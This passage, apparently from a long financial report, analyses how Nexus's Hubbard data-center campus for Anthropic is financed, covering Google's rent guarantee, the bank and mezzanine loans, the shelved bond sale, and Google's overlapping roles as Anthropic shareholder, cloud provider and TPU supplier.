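Google gets the 20% stake, and Dina argues that it also uses the guarantees to sell its TPUs in competition with Nvidia. Anthropic plans to use TPUs at Hubbard, so if it fails, Google can move into buildings already designed for its chips. An ordinary bank could do little with an empty data center, so Google is better placed than most to take this risk.

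### Concentrated risk

The main objection is that too much depends on too few companies. The Next Web observes that guarantees like Google's reassure lenders but concentrate the risk in fewer companies. Google also owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. If Anthropic collapsed, Google could have to pay the rent and also lose a large chip customer, the value of its stake in the campus, and money on its Anthropic shares.

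The right to reuse the buildings might be least valuable when Google needed it, because Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI falls sharply, and other companies would then be giving up space too. At the end of September, Alphabet had $130.5 billion of its own leases that had not yet begun, according to Sean. It could use Hubbard in place of some of that space if the market were strong, but might already have more space than it needed if the market were weak.

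Defenders of Google's guarantee can point out that without it, banks and other lenders would take the loss if Anthropic stopped paying, and they have less money than Google and less use for the buildings. Even if every tenant Alphabet covers defaulted and Alphabet recovered nothing, it would owe $48 billion, about a fifth of the cash and securities it held in June, and it could pay most of that over several years as the rent fell due.

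However, Alphabet has less money to spare than those figures suggest. Sean calculates that in the first nine months of 2026 it spent about $4.8 billion more on equipment and buildings than its operations brought in. It could still afford to take over Hubbard. The bigger concern is that demand falls generally and many guarantees come due together while Alphabet's own new data centers stand partly empty.

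A guarantee can also make lenders less careful, since they have less reason to ask whether the tenant can afford the rent. At Hubbard, lenders still have to worry about construction and power, so they have good reason to examine Nexus and its permits. But they have much less reason to ask whether Anthropic might stop paying because of the mismatch Kahn describes between its fixed costs and customers who can leave.

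### Is the debt hidden?

Critics also object that these deals hide debt. Dina describes Google's guarantees as moving risk "off the books", and Forkast News counts $71 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips that sits in separate companies set up to hold it, not on Anthropic's balance sheet.

Alphabet discloses the maximum it could owe under its guarantees every quarter and records its estimate of the likely cost as a liability, so "hidden" is too strong a word for Google's commitments. The full $48 billion is not on its balance sheet because it owes that money only if the tenants it backs fail. Anthropic has disclosed the total of the leases it has signed that have not yet started. Under US accounting rules, a lease normally goes on the tenant's balance sheet when it starts, so most of Hubbard's rent should appear on Anthropic's as Nexus hands over the buildings.

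The critics have a stronger case when they complain that the debts are hard to trace. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the $35 billion chip financing from the filings of four other companies. Hubbard's financing would be harder to trace, because Nexus is private and both Alphabet and Anthropic report only combined totals for many sites. An Alphabet shareholder can see that the company has guaranteed $48 billion of other companies' obligations, but not how much of that depends on Anthropic. If most of it does, Alphabet's risk from the guarantees is mostly concentrated in one company.

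## The loans that pay for construction

Nexus has to pay for the Hubbard campus long before it can collect rent. It raised the money in stages between late 2025 and August 2026, from a private equity firm, from Eagle Point and from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley. The banks planned to pass their loan on to bond investors in the autumn of 2026, but reportedly shelved the sale.

### Transition Equity Partners' investment

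The first outside money Nexus announced was an equity investment from Transition Equity Partners in December 2025, in which the firm paid cash for a share of the company. Equity investors receive no interest, have no fixed repayment date and take the first losses if a project fails, so lenders like projects to have plenty of equity.

The size of the investment is not public. Nexus Data Centers described Transition Equity Partners as a "mid-market" firm in its announcement, and such firms usually put tens or hundreds of millions of dollars into one company. Transition's money probably covered early equipment payments and only a small part of the campus's eventual cost.

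### Eagle Point's early loans

Farmland alone could not have supported the $150 million loan that Eagle Point first considered around September 2025. At an assumed price of $10,000 an acre, 2,900 acres would be worth $29 million. The rest of the value had to come from what Nexus had added or could add to the land, such as its gas engines, the permit for them and access to a pipeline.

The two loans that followed totaled at least $200 million. Eagle Point credited its equipment-finance specialists with part of the work, which suggests that the engines became part of the collateral.

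Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing* cites a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that lists one of these loans, a senior secured loan to Nexus Apex Holdings, at the end of 2025. The interest rate was 11 percentage points above three-month SOFR. SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds, and lenders use it as the base for floating-rate dollar loans. It was a little under 4% at the time, so Nexus was paying nearly 15%.

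Other developers without a firm tenant have paid similar rates. Fermi, the company behind Project Matador near Amarillo, has only a non-binding letter of intent from its prospective tenant. Its turbine and equipment loans have interest rates of 12.3% to 16.9%, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The same source lists a rate of 7% for a loan that relies on a contract with Meta.

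Nexus still had good reason to borrow at 15%. Interest on $150 million at that rate is about $22 million a year. If HB1, the first building, has 250 MW of computers and Anthropic pays the same rent per megawatt as Fluidstack pays Cipher at Barber Lake, HB1 will earn about $37 million a month. Opening it one month earlier would then cover more than a year's interest on the early loan.

### The bank package

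By late July 2026, Nexus had a tenant, a guarantor and a much larger plan. The Energy Mag, citing CNBC, described a $15 billion package from a group of banks. It included a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility, so the facility was worth about $1 billion.

A bridge loan is a short bank loan that the borrower plans to replace soon with longer-term debt. Nexus would normally draw it in installments as construction proceeds and pay full interest only on what it has drawn. A revolving credit facility lets Nexus borrow, repay and borrow again, much like a credit card. Developers use these facilities for bills that arrive at awkward times, or to back the deposits that suppliers demand.

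The banks joined the financing after Anthropic had won the tenancy and Google had agreed to its guarantee. *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), 智通财经's Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, cites a person familiar with the deal as saying that both steps made the financing easier to arrange. The interest rate is not public, but it should be far below 15%, because the banks can rely on Google for the rent once the buildings are finished.

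### The mezzanine loan and the decision to build

Eagle Point announced the last piece of the financing, a mezzanine loan of about $1.3 billion, on 19 August. It was the largest investor in the loan, and others supplied an undisclosed share. The loan was nearly nine times the size of the one Eagle Point had first considered eleven months earlier.

Eagle Point calls it a HoldCo loan because the borrower is a holding company above the project. In a typical structure of this kind, a project company owns the campus, signs the leases and owes the banks. The holding company owns the project company's shares and owes the mezzanine lenders. The project company uses the rent to pay its running costs and the banks, and only what remains can go to the holding company to pay Eagle Point. If the holding company defaults, its lenders can usually seize its shares in the project company, but the project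 company still owes the banks the full amount.

Eagle Point said this loan completed the funding for the first phase and allowed Nexus to reach its final investment decision. w.media reported that Van der Walt, Nexus's chief executive, thanked the firm for its support "across four financings". Public accounts identify only three: the two early loans and the mezzanine loan. The fourth could be another short loan made between March and August, or one of the three enlarged and counted twice.

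When Nexus formally committed to the project in August, it had already been building for months, so the commitment mainly meant that it could now pay to finish construction. Developers usually want their main permits before they commit, but Nexus's turbine application was still pending. In March, Nexus had called Hubbard "our first fully permitted campus" in its section of the Eagle Point release, which was true only of the engines.

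### Who gets repaid first

The table lists the funding in order of repayment. The ranks of the credit facility and the owners are unconfirmed and based on normal practice.

| Funding | Amount | Provider | Rank | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early loans | At least $200 million | Eagle Point | First when made, probably since repaid | SOFR plus 11 points on one loan |
| Bridge loan | $14 billion | Banks led by Morgan Stanley | First | Not public |
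| Revolving credit facility | About $1 billion | The same banks | First, alongside the bridge loan | Not public |
| Mezzanine loan | About $1.3 billion | Eagle Point and others | After the banks | Not public |
| Equity | Not public | Nexus's owners and, reportedly, Google | Last | No fixed return |

The early loans have probably been repaid. Banks lending $15 billion would want the first claim on the land and the engines, and borrowers usually provide that by using the new money to repay the earlier lender.

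Suppose Nexus had borrowed the full amount of its loans and the campus then failed and sold for $14 billion. The banks would recover about 93% of their $15 billion, and Eagle Point and the owners would receive nothing. At a sale price of $15.8 billion, the banks would be repaid in full and the mezzanine lenders would get back $500 million less than they lent. The owners would recover money only if the price exceeded $16.3 billion.

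The $1.3 billion therefore protects the banks much as equity would, and they may have insisted on it because there was little equity. The two loans make up the whole $16 billion package, so any money from the owners is additional. If the owners put in $1 billion, debt would still pay for about 94% of the project. Lenders to large infrastructure projects have often asked owners for 20% to 30% of the cost, which at Hubbard would mean at least $4 billion. Google's reported stake of about 20% does not necessarily mean that it put in cash, because it was to receive the stake in return for its guarantee.

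### How $5 billion became $16 billion

Little of the first phase's growth is on the record. The state register accounts for only $800 million, and the larger figures come from unnamed people who spoke to the FT in March, CNBC in July and Bloomberg in August. No public document explains the difference between the $5 billion and $16 billion figures.

Separate financing will pay for the TPUs, according to 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？*, a Chinese summary of an FT report of 5 August, so chips do not account for the $16 billion. The package would be too small to cover them anyway. In October Anthropic was raising about $60 billion to buy 1.5 GW of TPUs, according to *Anthropic也要付10%高息 AI债市怎么了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. At that price of $40 billion per gigawatt, $16 billion would buy chips for only 400 MW and leave nothing for buildings or generators.

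A rough estimate from typical US building costs comes much closer. The figures below assume $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of IT load, $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt of gas plant, and that Nexus pays two years of interest on a loan that is half drawn on average.

| Cost | 500 MW of computers, 800 MW plant | 1 GW of computers, 1.6 GW plant |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $5 billion to $6 billion | $10 billion to $12 billion |
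| Gas plant | $1.6 billion to $2 billion | $3.2 billion to $4 billion |
| Interest during construction | about $0.5 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| Total | about $7 billion to $8.5 billion | about $14 billion to $17 billion |

The FT's figure of more than $5 billion may have covered only the buildings and their equipment. Adding a power plant and interest would bring the cost of a 500 MW phase to about half the August package. The other half is hard to explain unless Nexus enlarged the phase. The estimate is therefore evidence that the project grew between March and July.

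Some of the $16 billion may also be a safety margin. That figure is the most Nexus can borrow, and it might never borrow all of it. But borrowers pay fees on the money they reserve, so Nexus is unlikely to have arranged billions more than it expected to need.

### What a percentage point costs

Each percentage point of interest on the bank package costs $150 million a year, as much as Eagle Point first considered lending to the whole project. At the interest rate on its early loan, Nexus would owe the banks about $2.2 billion a year, more than the $1.8 billion a year that 1 GW of computers would bring in at Cipher's rental rate.

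At 7.5%, the interest would be about $1.13 billion, leaving $675 million of that rent. Nexus would need that money to run the campus, repay the loans, pay Eagle Point and give the owners a return. At 9%, $450 million would remain, a third less. Anthropic's payments for power would add to what remains in either case, but they also have to cover fuel and running the plant.

An interest rate of 7% to 8% is a fair guess for a project with a strong guarantor. Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds that pay 7.5% of face value a year for an Oracle data center in Saline Township, Michigan, according to AllMind's *Oracle Data Center $16 Billion Financing Gets Over The Line*. It sold them slightly below face value, so buyers earn about 7.6%. Like Hubbard, that campus is designed for more than 1 GW. Oracle's own contract supports it, while Google's support for Hubbard begins only when the buildings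 are complete.

Eagle Point's mezzanine loan must cost more because it ranks lower. Cailian Press (财联社) reports that the private equity firm Blackstone will receive 10% on the junior part of Anthropic's October chip financing. If the mezzanine rate at Hubbard is between that and the 15% on the early loan, Nexus pays $130 million to $195 million a year in interest on it.

### The planned exit

The banks intended to hold their $15 billion bridge loan only briefly. In July a source told Octus that bonds or new loans would replace it in the fall. In August the FT reported a plan to refinance the loan as soon as Nexus had drawn the money. The plan was to sell several bonds and perhaps place part of the debt in the leveraged loan market, where investment funds buy loans to lower-rated companies. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the plan, presents it as a sign that Wall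 Street lenders were increasingly reluctant to keep AI debt on their own books.

Banks have to hold capital against every loan, so a loan they can't sell ties up capital they could use to make another. Several banks were already struggling to find buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt for data centers leased to Oracle, according to 董. Pension funds, insurers and other bond investors have far more money than banks for long-term lending, and usually accept a lower rate than banks would charge to hold a loan of this size for years.

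Such bonds are usually sold privately under Rule 144A. The Information explains that a developer sells the bonds to investment banks, which immediately resell them to large institutions. The institutions can then trade them among themselves, even though the bonds aren't registered for public sale. Skipping registration saves time, but Nexus would still need a credit rating, which it has never had.

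The bonds were likely to be rated below investment grade, making them high-yield bonds, despite Google's guarantee. Developers usually replace construction debt after a project is finished, but this sale was planned for a year before HB1's completion. Investors would therefore bear the risk of delays and cost overruns until Google's backing took effect. They would also have to assess a power plant and a data center in one bond. A Meta project with its own power supply, Project Walleye, reportedly had to offer investors a higher return for this reason.

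Morgan Stanley had done similar but smaller deals. In December 2025 it led a sale of $1.28 billion of five-year high-yield bonds for a Google-linked data center at Abernathy, Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). Replacing the Hubbard bridge loan would take eleven times as much. The investment bank JPMorgan expects high-yield bonds and leveraged loans to provide about $350 billion for data centers over five years, an average of $70 billion a year. Replacing the Hubbard loan would use a fifth of that yearly average.

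智通财经 describes a high-yield bond sale later in the year as only one possibility for Nexus, so the plan was also less firm than some headlines suggested. As far as anyone has reported, the loan agreements did not commit Nexus to a date for the sale.

### The shelved sale

In late October a news aggregator reported that seven banks holding about $2 billion each had shelved the sale. The claim is second-hand, but those holdings would total about $14 billion, the size of the bridge loan that CNBC had described three months earlier.

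Two explanations are plausible. The governor's September pause on permits was a serious problem for Hubbard because it threatened the turbines. The market for lower-rated data center debt had also weakened since the summer, which would have made any sale expensive.

财联社 cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that the average price of high-yield data center bonds fell from 101 in June to almost 95 in mid-October, where 100 is the amount the borrower must repay. For a five-year bond with a 7.5% coupon, that drop raises a new buyer's return from about 7.3% to 8.8%. Nexus would have had to offer a comparable return, and the extra 1.5 points on $14 billion of bonds would cost it $210 million a year.

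Investors were also charging data centers more interest than they charged other risky borrowers. Goldman put the extra interest over government bonds at more than 4 percentage points for data center debt and about 2.5 points for similarly rated companies outside AI.

Much of the pressure came from the number of deals. Bond sales to fund projects, many of them data centers, had reached $106 billion in the United States by mid-October, compared with $37 billion in all of 2025. The head of leveraged finance at MetLife Investment Management told reporters that credit quality had not changed over the past year, but that investors faced another year and a half of new supply. Borrowers seemed willing to pay higher interest on each new deal, so investors who bought early took losses and had reason to wait. A $14 billion sale would have needed a great many of them to buy at once.

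Large loans without Hubbard's permit problem were also hard to sell. In September banks were trying to sell an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center in New Mexico. The loan was quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, and banks had to keep more of it than they had planned, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, a Chinese report that draws partly on the FT. Oracle's credit rating was still investment grade, one notch above junk. If Hubbard's banks had sold $14 billion of debt at 90 cents on the dollar, they would have lost $1.4 billion, or $200 million each.

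Smaller borrowers could still raise money if they accepted harsh terms. Volta, an AI cloud startup, raised $5 billion in October for a project in Norway linked to Anthropic. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw the high interest rate and a credit-rating provision as signs that lenders were nervous. Investors in the loan earn more than 11%, and Volta must pay a penalty if it repays early. The banks underwrote only $1.3 billion of the loan, leaving the $3.7 billion for chips to other lenders. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, also had to make big concessions to investors, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

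### How much the permit mattered

Texas politics probably made a bad market worse for Hubbard. Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes the August pause on grid connections. The pause does little to explain the delay at Hubbard, because the campus is off-grid, but it may have worried investors. Troutman Pepper Locke advised those financing infrastructure for large power users to check how the pause affected their security and funding schedules.

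The September pause on environmental permits was a much better reason to wait, because it covered most of the period when the banks had hoped to sell. A buyer would have wanted to know when the turbines could run, and neither Nexus nor Morgan Stanley could have given a date. A rating agency would have faced the same question, because a long delay could leave finished buildings earning little rent, and no payment from Google would make up for it.

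The weaker market was still probably the main cause. It had been falling since June, well before the permit order, and it also stalled the Oracle loan in another state. The permit helps explain why Hubbard's banks preferred to wait rather than accept a high price, as Volta and CleanSpark had. Investors can price ordinary construction risk, but a permit delay with no end date is harder to price, and the banks could expect better terms once Nexus had the permit.

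Texas resumed permit reviews in November, though it had not approved the turbines by the middle of the month. Lending conditions did not obviously improve. *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, describes banks tightening terms even for projects whose debts large technology companies guarantee. But TeraWulf, which is developing a site for Anthropic in Kentucky, was planning a $5 billion bond sale in November, so at least one other Anthropic landlord thought investors would buy.

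### What waiting costs

Nexus can draw on the bridge loan whether or not the banks find buyers for it, so construction does not depend on the bond sale. The delay hurts the banks first, because each has about $2 billion committed to a single unfinished campus, which leaves less room for other loans.

Nexus's difficulty comes when the bridge loan falls due. Neither Nexus nor the banks have published that date, but such loans often last one to three years. Cape Fear Advisors lists a one-year bridge loan to Core Scientific, another data center company. With the same term, Hubbard's loan would fall due around August 2027, two months before HB1 is finished and before Google's guarantee could reassure investors. With a two-year term, Nexus could show investors at least two completed buildings, and perhaps running turbines, by the time the loan fell due.

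If Nexus could not replace the loan in time, the banks would probably extend it, because they would have little to gain from seizing a half-built campus. They could charge more for the extension, and bridge loans often become more expensive over time to encourage the borrower to refinance. Unless the leases allow Anthropic's rent to rise to match, the extra interest would come out of the money left for Eagle Point and the owners. One additional percentage point on $14 billion would be $140 million a year, roughly what the mezzanine loan itself may cost.

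## Google as chip supplier, cloud provider and shareholder

Google's guarantee at Hubbard is a small part of its business with Anthropic. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, will receive at least $121.3 billion from it for cloud computing by 2033, and designs the chips that Anthropic reportedly plans to install at the campus.

### Google's shares in Anthropic

Google held 13.7% of Anthropic after the company's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). This was close to the roughly 14% that Fortune (2026) reported in June from court documents. Amazon held 14.7%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two stakes at a combined total of more than $300 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Google's stake accounts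 for about $145 billion of that.

Google's shares in Anthropic give it a much bigger financial interest in the company's success than the Hubbard campus does. If Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, Google would lose about $14.5 billion on paper, nearly as much as the bank loan for the campus.

Google has financed Anthropic since 2023, partly through loans that later converted into shares. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the latest agreement, as disclosed in the S-1. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To receive the additional money, Anthropic must meet revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing agreements with other companies. Google can postpone any payment tied to the revenue targets.

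Anthropic had drawn none of the promised $20 billion in financing by the end of June. Google also had an option to buy shares alongside the IPO, and any purchase would reduce the financing by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google committed $10 billion, which should leave about $10 billion of the financing available.

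Anthropic said in April that Alphabet planned to invest up to $40 billion, according to Austin Globe. That figure was widely reported, but the March purchase and the promised financing total only $30 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the underlying contracts that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Adding the first $10 billion would give $40 billion, but it would not explain why the S-1 describes only $20 billion as available. The firmest figure for 2026 is the $20 billion of shares that Google bought in March and at the IPO.

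Google gets little formal control over Anthropic in return. Its shares carry no votes while it holds them, but they become ordinary voting stock if it sells them. Its agreement also limits its ownership to 14.99%, although Google can waive the limit.

### The cloud and chip agreements

Anthropic and Google announced their first very large chip agreement, for up to one million TPUs, in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that the agreement is due to provide 1 GW of capacity in 2026. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second agreement, with Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs starting in 2027. In a securities filing the same day, Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 GW, in addition to the first gigawatt.

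Broadcom develops TPUs with Google and supplies the finished hardware. In a filing, it committed to designing and supplying future generations of the chip through 2031. Anthropic can therefore either rent TPU computing from Google's cloud business or lease the equipment from Broadcom or another owner.

The table takes its dollar amounts from the S-1. Where the amended version of 2 November has newer figures, the table uses those, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

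| Commitment | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes it even if it uses less |
| More TPU capacity, from Google and others | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | An estimate that depends on delivery, price and deployment |
| Equipment leases, probably from Broadcom | $125.2 billion before interest | Five years | Rent under a lease |

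The Google Cloud minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October version of the S-1. Anthropic and Google signed that contract in March and amended it until October, so the increase probably reflects a late change to the terms. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference. Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach.

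An earlier press report put Anthropic's planned spending on Google's cloud and chips at $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. The minimum in the S-1 is $121.3 billion, which averages about $16.5 billion a year. Zinner could not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements. The $79 billion difference would be accounted for if Google supplied between half and two-thirds of the extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, but the periods don't match, so this is only one possibility. The $200 billion is best treated as an estimate of what Anthropic might spend, and the $121.3 billion as what it has promised.

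### Which chips will go into Hubbard

The chips at Hubbard will almost certainly be TPUs. On 31 July 2026 Yicai reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google would provide chips for the campus as well as the guarantee. Yicai did not name the type, but Quartz reported that Anthropic planned to install TPUs, and the FT treated the TPUs as a separate purchase in its August account of the financing. Neither Google nor Anthropic has confirmed the choice of chip.

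The generation of chips the campus will use is not public. HB1, the first building, is due for completion in October 2027, so it will probably receive the next-generation chips that Anthropic expects from 2027 onward.

Anthropic's first big chip financing, $34.5 billion of debt, was for sites other than Hubbard. The case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, links the debt to more than 1 GW of TPUs and five data centers leased to Fluidstack. Those five sites have 1.43 GW of IT capacity in total, enough for all the chips the debt paid for, so Hubbard's chips must come from a later purchase. They may be part of the additional 1.5 GW of TPUs for which Anthropic was raising $60 billion in October.

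Anthropic could still choose different chips for some of the buildings. It prefers to choose chips late, and Forlini reports that it has built software to distribute work among TPUs and chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. But a data hall's cooling and cabling must suit its equipment, so switching becomes more expensive as construction advances. Google, as the guarantor, probably also has some say in the choice.

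### Renting TPUs from Google and leasing them for Hubbard

Google Cloud charges Anthropic one price that covers the chips, their upkeep and the electricity. At Hubbard, Anthropic will pay for each of these separately. The terms for Hubbard's chips are private, so the right-hand column is based on the assumption that Anthropic leases them as it does for the Fluidstack sites.

| | Rented through Google Cloud | Leased for Hubbard |
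|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Google | Probably Broadcom or a company set up to hold them |
| Owner of the building | Google or its landlord | Nexus |
| Who runs the machines | Google | Anthropic or an operator it hires |
| Who pays for power | Google | Anthropic, under its power-purchase agreements |
| If Anthropic needs less | It still owes the minimum | It still owes rent on the building and the chips |

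In the $34.5 billion financing, for example, AI XPV Platform holds the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI. Its investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks of TPUs arrive, so they rarely have much more at risk than the equipment could cover. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining shortfall on the safer part of the debt.

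Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic directly and has agreed to accept notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for up to $42 billion of the rent. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. The rate is high compared with the 5.75% on most of AI XPV's debt, but the notes would let Anthropic use the chips before it had to pay the rent in cash.

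Sources differ on how Anthropic will get most of the 2027 chips. DataCenterNews' *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal with Google, Broadcom* (2026) reported in April that the 3.5 GW would come through Google Cloud, but the S-1 suggests that Anthropic will lease most of those chips instead. Broadcom's note agreement took effect on 31 March, six days before the companies announced the capacity. The $125.2 billion of equipment rent would also buy about 3.6 GW of TPUs at AI XPV's price of roughly $34.5 billion per gigawatt, though the close match could be a coincidence.

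If so, Anthropic needs somewhere to put them. The five Fluidstack sites are already mostly committed, which helps explain why Anthropic wanted a campus like Hubbard, with room for about 1 GW of computers if the whole power plant is built.

### How many chips 500 MW could run

The simplest ratio comes from the October 2025 agreement, where one million TPUs for 1 GW works out to one kilowatt per chip. At that ratio, 500 MW would run 500,000 TPUs. That is probably too many, because a million was the most Anthropic might use under the agreement. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, also describes the million as a potential total. It is also unclear whether the gigawatt includes cooling.

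The hardware gives a better ratio of power to chips. Google introduced its Ironwood TPU in 2025 and connects up to 9,216 of these chips into a pod, which draws nearly 10 MW, or just under 1.1 kW per chip. Fifty full pods would use about 500 MW and contain 460,800 chips.

Newer AI chips have tended to draw more power than their predecessors, so the table also includes 1.5 and 2 kilowatts. These figures are assumptions, not specifications of a future TPU. The second column assumes that the whole site draws 500 MW, including overhead equal to a fifth of the IT load. The third uses the 300 MW IT load that the permitted gas engines could reliably power.

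| Power per chip | 500 MW of computers | 500 MW for the whole site | Permitted engines only | 1 GW of computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW (October 2025 ratio) | 500,000 | 420,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.1 kW (Ironwood pod) | 460,000 | 380,000 | 280,000 | 920,000 |
| 1.5 kW | 330,000 | 280,000 | 200,000 | 670,000 |
| 2 kW | 250,000 | 210,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

A reasonable estimate for 500 MW of computers is 250,000 to 460,000 chips. The number is more likely to be in the lower half of that range if Anthropic waits for newer hardware. Fewer chips could still provide as much computing, because a chip that uses twice the power usually does more than twice the work.

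The cost estimate depends less on the number of chips. Anthropic's two chip financings imply a price of $34.5 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, so equipment for 500 MW would cost about $17 billion to $20 billion.

### The money between Google and Anthropic

Google owns part of the tenant at Hubbard, guarantees the tenant's rent, designs the chips and is due to own about 20% of the landlord's project, as Tolomia reported in July.

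| Google's role | What Google provides | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | $20 billion for shares in 2026, plus earlier investments | 13.7% of Anthropic |
| Cloud provider | Computing in its own data centers | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Chip designer | TPUs, supplied with Broadcom | An unpublished share of the chip sales |
| Guarantor at Hubbard | A promise to cover rent and power | About 20% of the project, reportedly |
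| Customer and reseller | Payments for Claude | Models for its own products and cloud customers |

Some of the money Google pays for Anthropic shares can return to Google, since Anthropic can spend it on Google's cloud, on TPUs or on rent at Hubbard. Little of the rent would reach Google through its stake in the campus, because Nexus pays its lenders first.

The cloud contract involves much more money. Google's $20 billion of share purchases in 2026 would cover about 14 months of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Google Cloud, or about 16% of the minimum payments over the life of the contract. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, other investors or lenders.

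Anthropic gets more computing than it could have paid for from its own revenue when it began these deals. Google gets a large outside customer for its TPUs, which spreads the cost of developing them. Google is also partly protected when customers choose Claude over its own Gemini models, because it profits from Claude through its Anthropic shares and its cloud marketplace.

### Whether the arrangement inflates demand

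Critics worry that a supplier who finances its own customer makes demand look stronger than it is. Google can report Anthropic's commitments as future cloud sales and the rise in Anthropic's share price as profit. Amazon, which has a similar relationship with Anthropic, booked more income from its Anthropic investment in one quarter of 2026 than it earned from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In the late 1990s, the telephone-equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent their customers money to buy equipment and lost heavily when many of those customers failed.

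Anthropic's revenue is the best answer to the concern that its financing is circular, because most of it comes from businesses and individuals who pay to use Claude. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also customers, so part of the revenue is circular. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents of every dollar, according to Sean. A year and a half earlier, it had spent about $2.50 on computing for each dollar of revenue. It also made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

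Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Customers paid $16.3 billion for services that took less than $3 billion of computing to deliver, so demand for existing models is real and profitable. But most of the computing went into developing new models, and its value depends on whether customers will pay for those too.

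Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Revenue would have to grow to cover both these commitments and staff, and it may not grow fast enough. Anthropic has time, because it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Much of that money came from investors, though, so it reflects their confidence in future demand more than demand itself.

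Investors in AI XPV, who had no chips to sell, lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% without Broadcom's support. That rate was 2.75 percentage points higher than on the largest supported part of the debt, partly because these investors would be repaid later. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that investors will accept Anthropic's risk directly, but they did so for only 13% of the debt, and a supplier's promise backed the rest.

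In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on how much the largest AI companies could expand their computing, at least if established suppliers took on part of the risk. The reported shelving of Hubbard's bond sale has since shown that a supplier's support does not guarantee buyers for the debt.

### Anthropic's dependence on Google

Google also competes with Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, Forlini reports. It also warned that they could learn things about its business that would help them compete.

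Google's shares in Anthropic only partly remove that conflict. Google keeps all the profit from Gemini but has a claim on only 13.7% of Anthropic's. If a customer switched from Claude to Gemini, and $1 of profit moved from Anthropic to Google, Google would gain $1 and lose about 14 cents through its shares. Google therefore has an incentive to win individual customers from Anthropic, though it would be foolish to ruin a company in which it owns $145 billion of stock.

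Google can postpone promised financing that is tied to revenue targets, so it could delay the money just when sales had disappointed and Anthropic most needed cash. The risk is minor, because only about $10 billion remains to be drawn and Anthropic has more than ten times that much in hand.

Anthropic limits its dependence on Google mainly by using many suppliers. Its minimum commitment to Google Cloud is about 14% of the $895.4 billion it has committed to computing and infrastructure. If the $125.2 billion of equipment leases is all for TPUs, more than a quarter of the total depends on Google's cloud or chip designs, and Anthropic is more dependent on Google's chips than on its cloud.

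As long as Anthropic pays, Google can't divert the Hubbard campus's computers to Gemini, as it might with spare capacity in its own data centers. But Anthropic will still rely on Google for new generations of TPUs and for the software tools that run them. Anthropic could switch cloud providers more easily than it could replace a quarter of a million chips on a five-year lease.

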